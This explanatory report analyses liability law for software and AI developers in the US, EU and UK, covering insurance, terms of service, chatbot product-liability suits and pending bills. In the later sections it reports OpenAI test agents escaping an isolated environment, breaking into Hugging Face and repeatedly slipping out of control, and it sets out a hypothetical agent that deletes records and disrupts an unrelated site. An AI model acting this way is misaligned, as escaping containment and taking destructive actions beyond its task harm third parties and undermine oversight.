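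Ball's claim about growth has similar problems. Much cheaper chips, the worldwide market opened by the internet, and the tiny cost of copying a program could also explain it. Ball notes that Europe never had product liability as broad as America's, so if light liability were enough to produce a software boom, Europe should have had one too. He also lists other innovations with limited liability, including COVID vaccines and SpaceX launches, but governments tend to grant waivers to technologies they already want. The best evidence on his side is that lawsuits can drive companies out of a market. Several American makers of childhood vaccines stopped production in the 1980s as claims mounted, and in 1986 Congress created a compensation scheme. Software companies usually earn higher margins than those vaccine makers did, so they could absorb more claims before leaving.

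Only two states adopted UCITA, but publishers anywhere could choose Virginia law, so growth in Virginia's own software industry would reveal little about the law's effects. The European Union will offer another comparison. From 9 December 2026, it will treat standalone software as a product subject to strict liability, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. That comparison will also be imprecise, because companies often sell the same code in Europe and America, and American customers would share any improvement.

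### The safe harbour as a template

In March 2024, the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published a report on AI accountability. Its chapter on liability, *Liability Rules and Standards*, cites the 2023 strategy as an attempt to set out in general terms who should pay for insecure software, and as an example of a safe harbour tied to new liability rules.

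NTIA did not recommend a safe harbour for AI developers. It considered AI liability largely beyond the report's scope and expected courts, agencies and legislatures to work out the rules over time. It listed questions for them, such as whether liability should depend on fault and how to divide responsibility between the developer of a model and whoever deploys it. It wanted people affected by AI, as well as the companies that would benefit, to have a say on any safe harbour.

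Few commenters on the plans discussed safe harbours, and some who did were doubtful. Senator Dick Durbin urged the government to resist efforts to exempt those who develop, deploy or use AI. Global Partners Digital, a group that works on human rights and technology, thought liability waivers inappropriate. Protection for outside researchers who test AI systems had more support, but it would not cover the companies responsible for the faults they find. Companies were more concerned with how to divide the blame. Anthropic warned that holding developers solely responsible for all potential harms could hinder progress. Salesforce argued that its customers decide how to use its general-purpose tools and know more about the risks to the people affected.

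NTIA was firmer about regulation. Its *Cybersecurity and Privacy Accountability Mechanisms* (2024) recommended that the government require some safeguards, depending on the risk, and suggested extending the strategy's plans for consistent incident reporting to cover AI.

The report was advice, so it gave no company a defence in court. The safe harbour then lost its official backing when the 2023 strategy did, before Congress had tried it even on software. It would also be harder to design for AI. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) write in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that evidence on which practices work is thin even for ordinary software, and that there is little consensus on how to make AI systems safe beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

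### What cyber insurance suggests

Daniel Schwarcz, who studies insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that liability would make most AI systems much safer. They argue that companies facing new liability will insure against it, so the effect on their behaviour depends on how insurers set premiums. Companies have a reason to take care if doing so lowers their premiums, but it won't if insurers set premiums by size and industry.

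In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which precautions worked and reward customers for adopting them, as fire insurers do with sprinklers. The market grew, but insurers still struggle to price the risk. Companies did not disclose most incidents other than data breaches, and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future losses. In 2019 and 2020 a surge in ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay, surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums.

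Insurers also had trouble telling careful customers from careless ones. Most relied on questionnaires instead of technical inspections, partly because they feared losing business to less demanding competitors. A company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, a second check when someone logs in, while leaving some old accounts without it. After an attack, the lawyers insurers provided sometimes avoided recording which safeguards had failed, because a claimant might obtain the record.

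Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be at least as bad with AI. A victim may never learn that an attacker used AI to write malicious code. Many businesses depend on a few models, so one fault could lead a large share of an insurer's customers to file claims at once. They make an exception for risks such as self-driving car crashes, which are visible and frequent enough to yield good data. For most other risks, they would start with compulsory reporting, audits and tests, though they admit that regulators will face many of the same difficulties.

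Other accounts of cyber insurance are more favorable. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that the insurance market will adapt to AI as it did to cyber risk. American cyber insurance is now a $16.6 billion business. They also note that existing policies already cover some AI liability without mentioning it. Their argument answers the fear that companies won't be able to buy insurance, but a large market can pay claims without preventing many accidents. A reply to Schwarcz and Wolff, published by the Institute for Law & AI, points to start-ups, including its author's employer, competing to help insurers price AI risk.

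For now, some insurers are moving away from AI. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a 2025 assessment of generative AI against nine standard tests of insurability. Generative AI failed three tests outright and had difficulty meeting five more. The biggest problem was that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist.

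Exclusions weaken one part of Schwarcz and Wolff's argument. An AI developer that cannot insure against a harm must pay for it from its own assets, so it has more reason to prevent the harm, at least up to the value of those assets. If it cannot pay in full, victims bear the remaining cost. Geistfeld accordingly argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that the usual case for strict liability neglects how wider liability would affect insurance.

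Gabriel Weil, a law professor, still thinks liability should be the centrepiece of AI governance. His argument is economic and does not depend on the history of software. He says developers and their customers receive most of the benefits of more capable AI, while most of the risk falls on people who had no choice in the matter. Making developers pay for the harm would correct that imbalance.

Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability*, however, that liability gives companies too little reason to fund safety research that their competitors can copy. It is unlikely to reach diffuse harms such as election misinformation, and it has little influence on governments. A court also cannot collect full damages for a disaster that costs more than the company owns. Weil proposes addressing this last problem by making companies pay punitive damages, extra money meant as punishment, after smaller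 accidents that could have been far worse.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in resembles the kind of accident Weil has in mind. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that more capable agents with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. Weil admits that his remedy fails if a disaster comes without a smaller accident first.

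### The dispute of September 2026

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cited the break-in as one reason the leading AI companies should slow down together. Competitors that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law, so he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) had examined the antitrust problem in June.

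Three days later, on 15 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the government should not give AI companies "a liability exemption, which is what they are asking for", and that the best guarantee of safety was to hold them liable for what they build (Bracken, 2026, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that he again refused them a "liability shield" on television the following week.

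Bessent's description does not fit Amodei's request, because an antitrust waiver would protect companies from claims that they had colluded but would still let a person injured by an AI system sue. The description fits OpenAI better, because of a bill the company supported rather than because of the slowdown. *Don’t Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* (Wright, 2026) reports that earlier in 2026 OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill to shield developers from liability for some disasters, including those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people. OpenAI's policy chief said the company did not currently think an antitrust waiver was necessary.

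Accounts of the antitrust request also differ. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies asking Congress and regulators for a "broad exemption", not a narrow one. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to legislate an exemption. Teachout adds that the industry has sought a federal licensing agency and a block on state AI laws. Most tort law is state law, so the block could affect injured people, but only if Congress worded it broadly enough to cover their claims.

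Bessent's refusal would also change less than it seems to, because even without an exemption, AI companies could still use disclaimers and rely on the economic loss rule, as software makers do.

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, also opposed the waiver. He told the companies to slow down if they wished, and to stop demanding an approval process "that supersedes product liability". He was still open to transparency standards and audits by truly independent bodies, according to *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relayed a Bloomberg interview.

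Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026), he objects to people who use liability as an argument against regulation. Aviation has both, and he thinks commercial flying would not be safe without detailed rules. He had made the same case to the Senate in 2023, when Senator Josh Hawley asked why Congress should not just let people sue. Hawley argued that companies usually capture the agencies that regulate them, and that the threat of litigation is powerful. Marcus replied that existing law has gaps and that a lawsuit can take a decade or more. Mortenson, for example, did not get a final ruling until more than six years after its faulty bid.

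## Do the rules that protected software makers also protect AI developers?

In 2023, Senator Hawley asked why Congress should not just let people sue AI companies. Part of the answer was the rules that had already stopped Mortenson and others from recovering money from software makers. Those rules still protect AI developers well against customers and businesses that lose money, but much less when somebody is hurt.

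### Terms of service

AI companies write the same kinds of terms as software companies. In the consumer terms it used during 2025, OpenAI supplied its services "as is" and capped its total liability to a user at the greater of $100 and what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 if an agent deleted years of work. Anthropic's consumer terms used the same $100 figure but counted only six months of payments. They also disclaimed warranties for "actions", meaning things its model, Claude, does on a user's behalf.

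Business contracts usually cap liability at a year's fees. But both companies have promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over a model's output, so developers will accept some risks that matter enough to large customers.

Courts will not enforce every cap on liability. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. That ruling helps few customers, because an AI agent deleting files by mistake is not evidence that its developer meant harm.

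Terms of use do not bind people who never agreed to them. OpenAI has nonetheless cited its terms in defending a lawsuit filed in August 2025 by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. The company answered that Raine had broken its rules, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and that users accept the service at their own risk. A child's agreement would not normally block parents' claims for their own loss, and in California a minor can usually cancel a contract anyway. But the terms could still help OpenAI argue that it warned users or that Raine misused the product.

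### Whether a chatbot is a product

An injured person can sue without proving carelessness if the AI system counts as a product. The best-known American ruling on whether it does is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. She sued the company, its founders and Google for negligence and strict product liability, among other claims.

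The defendants replied that the app was a service, and that product law did not cover the ideas it conveyed. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of the federal court in Orlando, let most of the case continue. She ruled that Garcia could use product law against the app's design choices, such as failing to check users' ages, but not against the ideas and expression in its conversations. The readers of the mushroom guide in *Winter* complained only about its text, so their claim falls under ideas and expression. Conway also wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, which the First Amendment might have protected.

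The ruling is a weak precedent. Conway was deciding a motion to dismiss, so she had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and her reading of Florida law does not bind other courts. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, before a jury could hear the evidence or an appeals court could review Conway's reasoning.

California's courts now face the same question. San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) brings together at least five suits against OpenAI from Los Angeles and San Francisco. The title describes what the plaintiffs allege and does not settle whether ChatGPT is a product.

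Judges have disagreed about how liability law applies to social media. In October 2023 Carolyn Kuhl, a state judge in Los Angeles, refused to treat the platforms as products but let negligence claims go ahead. A month later Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in Oakland, examined the platforms feature by feature and allowed some of the product claims. In July 2025 a New York appeals court voted three to two to dismiss claims that recommendation algorithms had helped radicalise the gunman who killed ten people in Buffalo in 2022. The majority relied largely on Section 230, which protects platforms from liability for their users' posts. A chatbot company will find that defence harder to use, because its own model writes the text.

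Even if a court accepts that an AI system is a product, the claimant has to prove a defect, and many states require evidence of a feasible safer design. The National Law Review warns that this test may not suit AI systems, because nobody can trace a particular output to a specific piece of programming. Garcia avoided much of this difficulty by challenging features around the model, which a jury can understand without knowing why the model produced particular words. A business would have a harder time proving a defect if its AI agent deleted a database and no engineer could reconstruct why.

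### Purely financial loss

The economic loss rule covers product claims as well as negligence, so calling an AI system a product does little for a business that has only lost money. *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019) shows how firmly courts apply the rule when the loss didn't arise from a deal between the parties. A leaking storage well had driven thousands of households out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood for months, and local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. California's Supreme Court rejected their claims, partly because it saw no workable way to limit who could recover. The businesses' suppliers, for example, had presumably lost money too. An AI agent that took down a payment network would raise the same problem on a much larger scale.

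A claimant can avoid the rule by showing damage to property. Courts disagree on whether deleted data counts, so a company might have a claim for its wiped records but not for sales lost while its website was down.

### What counts as reasonable care

Courts never settled on a professional standard for programmers. AI developers may be easier to judge because they have published so many promises about their own conduct. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under the law. An injured person could still try to use a broken promise as evidence of carelessness, which gives companies a reason to promise less.

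In 2023, NIST, the standards agency behind the Secure Software Development Framework, published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. Texas passed a law in 2025 that gives companies a defence against the state's attorney general if they follow NIST's guidance, much like the safe harbour in the 2023 strategy. The law does not give injured people a right to sue.

Federal officials have so far mostly issued warnings. On 9 October 2026 a White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and remedy the harm. It did not say what would happen to companies that fail to do so, according to *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

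### When a user or an agent causes the harm

Software makers could blame the criminal who exploited a flaw. An AI developer can try the same argument when a user commits the harmful act, but it often has more warning than a software maker did. A student killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Court documents revealed more than 270 messages between him and ChatGPT, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The maker of a word processor would not know a customer's plans, but OpenAI had the conversation on its servers, so a claimant can argue that it could have foreseen the attack. The claimant would still have to show that OpenAI should have noticed and that a response would have made a difference.

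When an agent causes harm that no one told it to cause, there may be no criminal to blame, because the agent is not a legal person. The developer can still blame the deployer, the business that gave the agent its task and its passwords. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Eastland it was "unsettled" whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions.

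The lack of a human culprit also creates a problem for victims. The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts on its own. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), Weil warns that an agent might do something for which a person would be prosecuted, and that "no one could be liable under current law". Paul Ohm of Georgetown University made a similar point to a Senate subcommittee. Their doubts apply most strongly to crimes and to civil claims that depend on intent. Negligence does not require intent, so a person injured by a rogue agent could still sue a careless developer, but the economic loss rule could block a claim by a company that only lost money.

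### One agent and three claimants

Suppose a catering company pays for an AI agent to tidy its order records, but the agent deletes them. While trying to rebuild them, it sends so many requests to an unrelated restaurant-booking site that the site goes offline for a day. The caterer, working from memory, then serves nuts to a guest whose allergy was in the lost records, and she is hospitalized.

The caterer could sue the developer for breach of contract, but the contract probably disclaims most warranties and caps the developer's liability at a year's fees. The caterer would do better only if it had negotiated firmer promises or could prove fraud or wilful harm.

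The booking site never accepted those terms, so the cap does not apply to it. But its only loss was a day's sales, so the economic loss rule would probably block a negligence claim. A claim under the hacking law would require that someone intended the disruption.

The guest has the best case. She can sue the developer for negligence, and also for a defective product if the court accepts that the agent is a product. She has no contract with the developer, and the economic loss rule does not bar claims for bodily injury. The developer would answer that the caterer should have kept a backup and asked about allergies before serving anyone. A jury might well divide the blame between them, and her lawyer would probably sue both.

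### California's suit against OpenAI

Hugging Face was in much the same position as the booking site after the July 2026 break-in. OpenAI's agents had escaped a testing environment that was supposed to be isolated (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). OpenAI had not sold those experimental models to anyone. Product liability generally covers goods that a company has put on the market, so it would be an awkward basis for a claim by Hugging Face even if courts decided that AI systems are products.

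California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, avoided most of these barriers when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the whole community is entitled to, such as clean water or safe streets. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered the public by developing powerful models without adequate safeguards. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices he describes as risky, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026).

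The state does not have to show that an agent intended anything. It argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models in a flawed environment when it knew they were dangerous. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports. Evidence that competitors have the same problem could help OpenAI show that it met the industry's usual standard. That might not be enough, because American courts have held since *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without radios, that a whole industry's usual practice can be careless.

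The outcome of the nuisance claim is harder to predict. A California appeals court used the doctrine in 2017 to make paint companies pay for removing lead paint from homes, but Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused in 2021 to extend it to opioid marketing. OpenAI can also argue that one break-in, now over, is not a continuing danger. But Bonta's complaint alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

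Even if California won, Hugging Face would need to bring its own claim to be compensated. At least eight other states had already sued OpenAI, mostly over harm to users of its chatbot. Florida, the first of them to sue, calls ChatGPT a defective product, so its suit may test more directly than California's whether AI is legally a product.

### What the bills in Congress would change

Members of Congress have proposed three ways to make such claims easier. The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products. Its test for developers is a "failure to exercise reasonable care", as quoted in Reason's critical article *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). The bill would also make unexplained outputs less of an obstacle. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a court could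 infer a defect without proof of exactly what went wrong, if the incident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause and was not caused solely by something else. As introduced, the bill also restricts terms in developers' contracts with deployers that waive claims or unreasonably limit liability. Of the three claimants in the example, the bill would help the guest most.

Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy introduced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The bill is aimed at hacking and the requirement of intent, and would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack, and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. Operators would face a narrower test that depends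 on what they knew about the agent's behaviour, according to the Taiwanese news article *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026).

The hacking law already lets some victims sue for financial losses, so the bill could also allow a company like Hugging Face to sue despite the economic loss rule. The bill would depart from a protection Congress gave the software industry in 2001, when it added a sentence to the hacking law barring civil claims under it for negligently designed software. A developer that carelessly releases an agent able to hack would closely resemble the defendants that sentence protects, so the drafters need to make clear which rule prevails.

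Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would go furthest on the standard of care, by making developers liable even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* described the Act in October 2026 as draft legislation. How much it would help the booking site depends on whether the final text covers purely financial loss. None of the three proposals is law, and any bill this Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse.

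### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Union has removed several of these barriers through Directive 2024/2853 on product liability. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. It defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it online. The manufacturer is strictly liable for defects and cannot avoid that liability through its terms of service. It also cannot reduce what it owes an injured person because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm. If the technology is so complex that the claimant would have excessive difficulty proving a defect or that it caused the harm, a court can presume what the claimant cannot prove, and the manufacturer then has to rebut the presumption.

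The directive protects only individuals, though, and only against certain kinds of harm, including death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that the owner does not use for work. If the catering accident happened in Paris, the guest could use the directive. The caterer could not, because it is a company and its records were for business, and neither could the booking site. European legislators have ended the argument over whether software is a product, but have left purely financial losses to contracts and national tort law.

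A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive of 2022, would have helped with those national claims. It would have kept the requirement of fault but let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and presume in some cases that a company's fault had caused the AI system's harmful output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament who had led work on the proposal, objected and tried to stop the withdrawal. A study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee that July favoured going further and imposing strict liability for high-risk AI.

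In the United Kingdom, the Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes strict liability for defective products, but it defines a product as goods or electricity, so it is unclear whether the Act covers standalone software. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has been reviewing the product liability rules and opened a consultation in October 2026. Ministers and Parliament would decide whether to make any changes.
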